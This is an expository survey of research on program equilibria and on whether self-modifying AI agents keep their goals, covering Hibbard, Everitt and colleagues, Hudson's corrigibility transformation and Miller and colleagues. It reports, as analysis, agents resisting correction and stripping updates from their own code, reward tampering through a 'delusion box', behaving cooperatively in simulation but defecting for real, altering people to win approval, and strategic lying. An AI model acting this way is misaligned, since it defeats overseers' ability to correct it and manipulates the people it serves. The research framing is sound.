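With shared random numbers, such programs can reach any average payoffs that the players could achieve by coordinating their moves, as long as each player gets more than the others could limit it to. Without shared random numbers, simulation achieves less. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who runs off alone gets 14, but if both of the others hire lawyers, everyone gets 9. Suppose one pirate's program runs off three quarters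 of the time. The others detect this independently, so both hire lawyers at most nine times in sixteen, and the first pirate still averages at least 10.75. Running off in response doesn't deter the first pirate either.

Cooper and colleagues prove that programs cannot sustain full cooperation in this game if they learn about each other only through simulation, have no shared random numbers, and are not allowed to punish a defector by running forever. Programs that compare code can sustain it. Simulation without shared random numbers works in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move. For other games, it is only partly known which payoffs it can achieve.

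### Readable and honest code

FairBot has to prove something about the other program. Cooper and colleagues note that this may be impossible if the other program is a large neural network, whereas a simulator only needs to run it. But if the network could tell a simulation from the real game, perhaps by checking a clock, it could cooperate in every simulation and defect in the real game.

An agent also can't prove or simulate anything useful if the other player shows it one program and runs another. Duclaux and colleagues formalize this for games in which each program receives only partial information about the other. If each player can always change its program's move without changing the information the other program receives, then the equilibria in which each player chooses one program with certainty have the same outcomes as the equilibria of the original game in which each player chooses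 one move with certainty. So in the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect in these equilibria.

Programs can sometimes cooperate without full access to each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues tested eight simple programs, including FairBot and unconditional cooperators and defectors. Each program received the probability that it was facing each of the eight, and cooperated if the total probability of those it would cooperate with reached a threshold. With a threshold of 80%, every equilibrium had mutual defection when this information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the other program's identity. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population in which successful programs spread reached it. With a threshold of 50%, removing 14% of the uncertainty was enough, but programs that required certainty needed full information.

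Such a sharp change may occur only with these eight programs. It also depends on assuming that the difficult proofs about failed searches don't fit within the limit. If they do fit, cooperation still appears when the programs have a lot of information, but there is no single threshold.

Designers may also write programs that mislead a reader. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write programs for such games and found both deceptive and cooperative strategies. FairBot's guarantee holds against deceptive programs if its theory is sound and it has the real code, since a misleading comment can't make a false statement provable. The guarantee doesn't cover a program that judges whether another one looks cooperative without proving that it will cooperate.

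### Agreeing on an outcome

Even honest, readable programs may be written to reach different outcomes. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can achieve any payoffs that independent choices could produce, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure against the others' harshest punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma above, one player could always cooperate while the other cooperated only 60% of the time. The first would average 1.8 and the second 3.8. Both payoffs are higher than under mutual defection, so some pair of programs makes this an equilibrium.

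Each designer wants to be the one who gets 3.8. If both submit programs that defect unless they get it, both get 1. FairBot and the grounded FairBot avoid this conflict because their designers have already chosen mutual cooperation. That is a natural choice in a symmetric game, but many bargaining problems have no such obvious compromise. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because defecting is the best response to a program that always defects.

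Designers may not reach any equilibrium, especially if they write their programs separately and never revise them. Critch, Dennis and Russell therefore argue for studying what programs do when they read each other's code, whether or not their designers chose them well.

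## Does a self-modelling agent keep its original goals?

An agent has no reason to change its goals if it judges the future by its present utility function, foresees how a change would affect its later actions, and interacts with agents that respond only to what it does. Hibbard's agent meets these conditions only roughly, and its designers want its utility function to improve over time. Other agents may also treat an agent better if it has different goals, in which case changing its goals can serve its original ones.

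### An ideal agent has nothing to gain

Hibbard first considers an agent with unlimited computing power that can replace its own policy at every step. A policy $\pi$ then gives, for each history, both an action and the policy to use next. If $\pi$ chooses action $a'$ and policy $\pi'$ after history $h$, its value is

$$v(\pi, h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi', ha'), \qquad v(\pi, ha) = \sum_o \rho(o \mid ha)\, v(\pi, hao)$$

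The ideal agent, $\pi^*$, always chooses the action and next policy that together have the highest value. If keeping its own policy is among the best options, it does so. Hibbard proves that it never switches:

1. Suppose that after some history it switches to another policy, $\pi'$. It switches only for a strict gain, so $\pi'$ must be worth more than $\pi^*$ would be after the same action.
2. That value is an average over possible observations, so there must be at least one observation after which $\pi'$ is worth more than $\pi^*$.
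3. The utility of the history so far is the same for both. The advantage of $\pi'$ must therefore come from what it chooses next.
4. But $\pi^*$ always makes the choice with the highest value, so $\pi'$ can't have an advantage.

The agent's utility function and discount therefore stay the same too. Its model of the world does change, but Hibbard makes these updates part of the agent's definition, so the agent doesn't choose whether to carry them out.

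The proof relies on four assumptions, and Hibbard's self-modelling agent breaks all of them:

| The proof assumes that the agent | Hibbard's agent | Hibbard's mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected utility | Only approximates this, with a limited record and limited computing power | Designers estimate its errors and don't let it act until they are small |
| Evaluates actions by applying its policy to future steps | Predicts values from its record | It still picks the highest expected value, and DeepMind's Atari player suggests that learned values can be accurate |
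| Is affected by the world only through observations | Runs on hardware that the world can damage or rewrite | It spends a lot of resources on defence |
| Never chooses at random | Can act at random to avoid prediction | It does so only when it expects this to have the highest value |

Hibbard would also leave out any action that directly rewrites the agent's program, but he concedes that no simple filter can catch actions that do so indirectly, such as building a second agent that modifies the first. He therefore concentrates on removing the agent's motive for such actions.

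### Three ways to value a future self

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show that the motive depends on how the agent values its future. They compare three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will choose all its later actions.
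- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but expects its later actions to come from whatever policy it has by then.

The example of the trader who offered the prospecting machine half a load of ore to start digging for gravel illustrates the difference. The machine has two steps left and a discount factor of 0.9, and it could instead survey, which is worth 0.81. Suppose gravel is everywhere, so digging for it always succeeds.

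| Agent | Value of the offer | Decision | Main risk of this design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, counting gravel | Accepts | It ends up caring only about survival |
| Ignorant | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.86, counting ore | Accepts | It damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5, counting ore | Refuses | It resists correction |

A hedonistic machine could do even better by installing a utility function that gives everything a score of 1. This is worth 1.9 over two steps, the maximum possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that this change is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. They imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. An ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself, because it doesn't expect the change to affect what it does. A realistic chess program would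 not use the bug, because a later version with constant utility would win fewer games.

Everitt and colleagues' main theorem covers realistic agents. If the initial policy is optimal, every policy the agent later adopts is also optimal by the original utility function, in all the situations that actually arise. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as switching to faster code that behaves the same way. The theorem is stronger than Hibbard's because it holds however the agent breaks ties, while his requires the agent to keep its policy whenever there is a tie. Everitt and colleagues also point out that Hibbard's result would hold for ignorant agents too. Their own theorem assumes that the agent knows which actions would modify it, and that nothing it observes depends on those modifications.

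An agent may keep a goal that was bad to begin with. A realistic chess program might still tamper with the chessboard software to get its reward without winning. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* models such tampering as a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. They argue that a reward-seeking agent will use the box by the time it thinks the probability that the box exists is above $1/(2-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward it expects without the box. If $\bar r$ is 0.5, this threshold is two thirds. In a simplified case where the world can also overwrite the agent's code, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to keep its code intact, so it keeps its goal but is useless to its designers.

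Philosophers also disagree about whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that it does not, since an agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to pursue any goal of its own. This is compatible with the theorem, because a realistic agent evaluates a change before making it, using its current utility function, and abandoning the goal usually scores badly on that function. The theorem describes agents defined to choose this way, and the hedonistic and ignorant agents show that other definitions are possible.

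### How small errors can grow

Everitt and colleagues' theorem requires perfect optimisation. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied what happens when an agent sometimes takes an action whose value is up to $\varepsilon$ below the best. In the worst case, the value it has lost by step $t$, as judged from that step onwards, is

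$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the loss can reach 0.1 by step 23, 1 by step 45, and 10 by step 67. No future can be worth more than 10, so by step 67 the agent may have lost all the value it could have obtained.

Discounting causes this growth. At the first step, the agent gives everything from step 45 onwards less than 1% of its full weight. A successor that will go badly wrong from step 45 therefore looks only about 0.01 worse than the best option, and an agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 may install it. An agent that can't modify itself avoids this problem because it chooses again at every step by the same standard.

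Errors of knowledge don't grow in this way. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma) = 0.2$, however long it runs. It makes the best choices according to the slightly wrong utility function, and it preserves that function. The loss from a slightly wrong world model or discount factor is also bounded, though the bounds differ.

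This matters for Hibbard's plan to wait until the agent's errors are small. His agent compares actions by learned estimates of their value, and if two estimates are each wrong by 0.005, it may choose an action that is 0.01 worse than the best. That is an error of optimisation, so a threshold that looks safe at first may not be safe later. However, Tětek and colleagues calculate the worst case, assuming that the agent can make any modification at any time and that nobody can correct it. A typical agent could do much better.

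### A utility function made of people's judgements

Designers would not want an agent to preserve the first version of some goals. Hibbard wants the utility function to express human values, but people are bad at writing theirs down. In one experiment he cites, men chose between photographs of two women, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Many of the men readily explained why they had chosen it.

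Hibbard's agent instead learns a model of the world that includes the people in it, and puts its questions to the modelled people. It shows each of them a simulation of a possible future, which they can explore, and asks for a rating between 0 and 1. The utility of the future is the average

$$u = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} f(r_d)$$

where $D$ is the set of people and $r_d$ is person $d$'s rating. The function $f$ makes improvements count for more when they go to people with low ratings. If $f$ is the square root, for example, raising a rating from 0.16 to 0.36 adds 0.2, but raising one from 0.64 to 0.84 adds only about 0.12.

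The utility function takes three histories as inputs. One determines which model the agent uses, another when the modelled people give their ratings, and the third which future they rate. Hibbard separates the second and third because people living in the future being rated would be poor judges of it. An agent that wanted their approval could get it by altering them. His example is an agent that operates on a man's brain to make him pleased with whatever it does.

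The same reasoning applies to births and deaths. The agent can't raise the average by creating people who are easy to please, because they don't belong to $D$ when it makes its calculation. If it expects someone to be dead when the ratings are due, that person's rating counts as 0. Leaving dead people out of the average would give the agent a reason to kill people who give low ratings.

### The conflict over updating

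The utility function should change over time as the agent's model of people gets more accurate and as people's values change. Hibbard thinks it would be a catastrophe for machines to run the world by our old values, just as we wouldn't want to live by the prejudices of past centuries.

One option is to score every action in the record by the values people hold at a single moment, and to update to a later moment from time to time. Suppose people now rate a town full of parks at 0.9 and a town full of libraries at 0.5, and the agent expects these ratings to swap. With a discount of 0.9, parks forever are worth 9 by today's ratings, and libraries forever are worth 5. The agent predicts that it will build libraries after the next update. By today's ratings, the update is as bad as the trader's gravel software. The agent therefore has a reason to remove the update from its own program, protecting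 its goal from its designers as it would from the trader.

Everitt and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of realistic agents. If an agent's utility function is supposed to change as it learns, the agent will want to become one that doesn't learn. It will resist designers who try to correct a mistake in its goal. It may also remove its own exploration, since exploring usually lowers expected utility. Kim and Lee's repair of Self-AIXI, however, depends on exploration.

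The other option is to score each action by the values people held just before it. The standard then changes over the course of the record, and the self-model learns how it changes. The agent therefore predicts its own updates and has no fixed standard by which the next one looks bad. But Hibbard warns that this gives the agent a reason to alter people. In his equations, the man in the brain surgery example would judge the operation by the values he had before it, so the operation might score badly, but his altered self would judge everything the agent did afterwards. If an agent changed people in many small steps, people it had already influenced would judge every step after the first.

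### Hibbard's remedy

Hibbard chooses the moving standard and adds a filter. If an action seems to have raised people's ratings by changing the people, the agent gives it a past value of 0, the lowest possible.

To detect such actions, the agent calculates the past value of an action at step $i$ in two ways. Write $V_i(n)$ for its value as judged by people at step $n$. The difference

$$\delta_i(n) = V_i(n) - V_i(i-1)$$

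compares people at some later step with people just before the action. Both groups rate the same events through the same model, so only the judges differ. A positive difference means that people have become easier to please. Hibbard offers three conditions, of which a designer must choose one:

- Condition 1 requires every difference from step $i$ to the present to be at most 0.
- Condition 2 requires their average to be at most 0.
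- Condition 3 multiplies the first difference by 1, the second by 2, and so on, and requires the total to be at most 0. This is the same as requiring that the best-fitting straight line, starting from zero just before the action, does not slope upwards.

Suppose an advertising campaign wins people over for one step and then they turn against what the agent is doing, with differences of 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. A second campaign annoys people at first but gradually wins them over, with differences of −0.2, 0 and 0.1.

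| | Brief success (0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | Slow success (−0.2, 0, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Condition 1: largest difference | 0.1, fails | 0.1, fails |
| Condition 2: average | −0.033, passes | −0.033, passes |
| Condition 3: weighted total | 0.1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.4, passes | −0.2 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.1, fails |

Condition 2 gives the same result for both campaigns. Condition 3 rejects only the slow one, which seems more worrying because its effect on people is still growing. But if the earlier differences stay the same as the record gets longer, the slow campaign passes all three conditions after one step and after two, so an agent could repeat it before Condition 3 rejects it. Condition 1 is the safest against manipulation, but it would reject almost anything that people come to appreciate, even briefly.

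None of the conditions separates changes that the agent caused from changes that would have happened anyway. If people become more contented for unrelated reasons, ordinary actions from before the change will fail the conditions. If people are becoming harder to please, an action that makes them slightly more compliant can pass. The filter would also penalise teaching someone to enjoy music if that person then rated a world with music more highly. This is a problem for Hibbard, who expects a good system to educate people and reduce poverty, and names these as major causes of change in human values.

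The remedy shows that an agent can have both a stable goal and a changing standard. Hibbard combines the changing standard and the filter in one utility function. It scores each new step by the values people held just before that step, and gives 0 if any past action fails the chosen condition. This function never changes, so his proposition applies, and an ideal agent would keep the function. However, after one failure, utility may stay at 0 whatever the agent does, which would leave the agent with no reason to prefer one action to another.

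### From past actions to future ones

The filter changes the scores of past actions, but the agent's next action depends on what its self-model predicts. Hibbard says the filter works only as well as the self-model generalises from past actions to new ones. Suppose the record contains three misleading advertisements, all with value 0. The simplest program that fits this record may predict low values for advertisements, for misleading people, or for anything that changes what people want. Only the last would also give a low value to putting a drug in the water supply.

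A new method of altering people may look nothing like the old ones, and the filter can't penalise it until the agent has used it. Hibbard addressed the similar problem with upgrades by forcing some on the agent during training. Few designers would want to force it to manipulate people too, but they could include records of manipulation by others in its training data. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the model will prevent such actions, and suggests estimating the probability that it does.

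The learned standard is also meant to remove the conflict over updating, but this too is unproven. Hibbard claims only that his agent is less likely to rewrite itself, because its definition includes no step that goes against what it has learned to value. To avoid adding such a step, for example, he would give the agent tools for checking that new hardware is reliable but not require it to use them, because the agent could gain by removing a compulsory check.

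He also admits that the whole proposal is complex and probably contains errors.

### A goal that accepts updates

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) takes a different approach to updating and starts by letting the agent refuse updates without penalty. Suppose a machine has to reach a target, and an order to shut down may arrive on the way. Under its original goal, going straight to the target and refusing the order is worth 0.9, going out of its way to press a button that blocks such orders is worth 0.8, and going straight there and accepting the order is worth 0.5.

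Hudson replaces the goal with one that rewards the machine as soon as it chooses an action. The reward is what the action would have been worth if the machine refused updates, plus a small bonus if it accepts them. With a bonus of 0.01, going straight there and accepting updates earns 0.91, more than any other choice. Only this immediate reward counts, so the machine has no reason to protect its goal for later.

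Hudson proves that the new goal gives an agent no incentive to avoid updates through the proper channels, provided that the original goal doesn't value self-preservation for its own sake. In experiments with simple grid worlds, standard training produced agents that resisted updates, but training with the new goal did not. The method needs accurate predictions of what would happen if the agent refused an update, and designers must ensure that every other way of blocking an update carries at least a small penalty.

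This removes the reason to delete the update more directly than Hibbard's learned standard does, but it doesn't help with the other half of his conflict. Apart from accepting updates, the new goal favours the same actions as the original, so if the original gave the agent a reason to alter people, the new one does too.

### When others can see the agent's goals

All these results ignore whether others can see an agent's goal change. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that an agent will often want to change its goal when others can see that goal. They give three conditions that should cover most cases: the agent cares how others treat it, others can at least partly observe its utility function, and the agent expects the change to lead to better outcomes as judged by its old utility function.

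Miller and colleagues give an example in which the last condition holds. A villain with a brain scanner will destroy everything the agent values unless its utility function changes. An agent might otherwise serve its old goal by behaving differently while keeping that goal, but acting as if the function had changed isn't enough here because the villain responds to the function itself.

Promises are a more ordinary case. Suppose Alice can be nice to the agent, which gives it a utility of 10, or mean, which gives it 2. The agent promises to reward her if she is nice, and giving the reward would lower its utility by 3. Once she has been nice, the agent does better by breaking its promise (10 instead of 7). Alice foresees this, so she is mean and the agent gets 2. If the agent first changes its utility function to include a penalty of 5 for breaking its promise, and Alice can see the change,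 it will keep the promise. Alice will then be nice, and the agent will get 7 by its old utility function.

Miller and colleagues describe other ways an agent could use changes to its own preferences. An agent that has to split $100 with someone could make itself hate any share below $80, which works well unless the other agent has done the same. It could make itself hate giving in to blackmail, but it would then need to distinguish a blackmailer from a barista who won't hand over a coffee until it pays. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible could make itself hate green ones and let its enemies see this, so that they would make green paperclips to hurt it.

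Complete honesty can be a mistake, though. Suppose an agent holds a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, and if they can't tell which it is, they only raid the fields. An agent known to be unable to lie will say so when the castle is strong, so attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If the agent loses 10 when the castle is destroyed and 2 when the fields are raided, an honest agent loses 5 on average, while an agent known to lie loses only 2.

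A series of such changes can also leave an agent opposing its original goal, even if it makes each one voluntarily. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser joins forces with a thumbtack maximiser, and each agrees to value both products equally. A more powerful agent, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens them with war unless they adopt its values. By their new utility function, the extra thumbtacks are worth the lost paperclips, so they agree, and the former paperclip maximiser now hates paperclips. It could have prevented this by adding a rule against any later change that is bad by its original standard. But this rule would make its partners trust it less, since its commitment to thumbtacks would then depend on how paperclips were affected.

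Miller and colleagues also consider a world where many equally advanced agents compete for scarce resources. If agents that devote more of their utility function to influencing others get more resources, the survivors may have given up nearly everything else they cared about. This conclusion depends on strong assumptions, including that the agents fail to agree to limit this competition.

### The assumption that gives way

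An agent that changes its goal for these reasons still judges the future by its present utility function and foresees how it will behave afterwards, so it is realistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense. But it violates their assumption that an agent's observations don't depend on its self-modifications. Hibbard's proposition similarly assumes that the environment can access the agent only through actions and observations, which is false if someone can read the agent's goals. Hudson's proof that the new goal doesn't reduce performance also assumes that the same action has the same results whatever the agent's goal.

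The trader also breaks the assumption, by paying only a machine that changes. The realistic machine still refused 0.5 loads of ore, because it could get 0.81 by surveying. If the trader offered 0.9, the machine would accept, and that would be the right choice by its original goal.

Miller and colleagues therefore give a convincing reason why goals may change, but changing the utility function isn't the only way to be trustworthy. An agent that follows the policy it would have chosen in advance can keep its promise to Alice without changing its original goal, if she can see how it makes decisions. It can refuse blackmail in the same way. Miller and colleagues mention that the choice of decision theory probably matters here, but don't explore it. Their argument is strongest when agents choose each action afresh and observers can read an agent's goals more easily than its reasoning.

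### More resources, prediction and changing goals together

Extra computing power has mixed effects on an agent whose goal is supposed to improve. It lets Hibbard's agent model people more accurately, which brings its utility function closer to what the designers intended. But *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that if an agent keeps enlarging the range of hypotheses it can consider, a limited number of corrections may eventually teach it nothing general. Ten yes-or-no corrections can pick out one hypothesis from about a thousand. If the agent considers a million, the same ten corrections may leave about a thousand that fit the past corrections but imply different actions. Hibbard's preference for short programs helps somewhat by ranking the remaining hypotheses, but the shortest one may not be what the designers meant.

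An upgrade may also change the agent's goal. Hudson notes that an agent might want to accept an update it would otherwise refuse if the update also made it more capable. Judged by the old goal, the extra ability can outweigh the loss of commitment, just as enough ore made the trader's software worth installing.

Greater power makes an agent less dependent on how others treat it. Miller and colleagues expect an agent that is far stronger than everyone else to keep its utility function, because it gains nothing by impressing them. If a strong agent still needs allies, they have more reason to fear that it is deceiving them as it becomes more capable, and it may have to use much of its new computing power to make its goals easy to check. It would still want to hide the random numbers that protect it from prediction in games like matching pennies.

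A goal that keeps changing is also a poor guarantee of what an agent will do. Miller and colleagues point out that others will rely less on an agent's reputation if it can rewrite its utility function. Hibbard's agent has a similar problem even if it never rewrites anything, because a promise that fits people's values today may not fit them in ten years. Anyone who can predict how it learns those values can influence it without touching its program, by persuading the people it learns from. If the persuasion makes them easier to please, the filter may give a value of 0 to things the agent did before the persuasion began, because it can't distinguish changes the agent caused from changes others caused.
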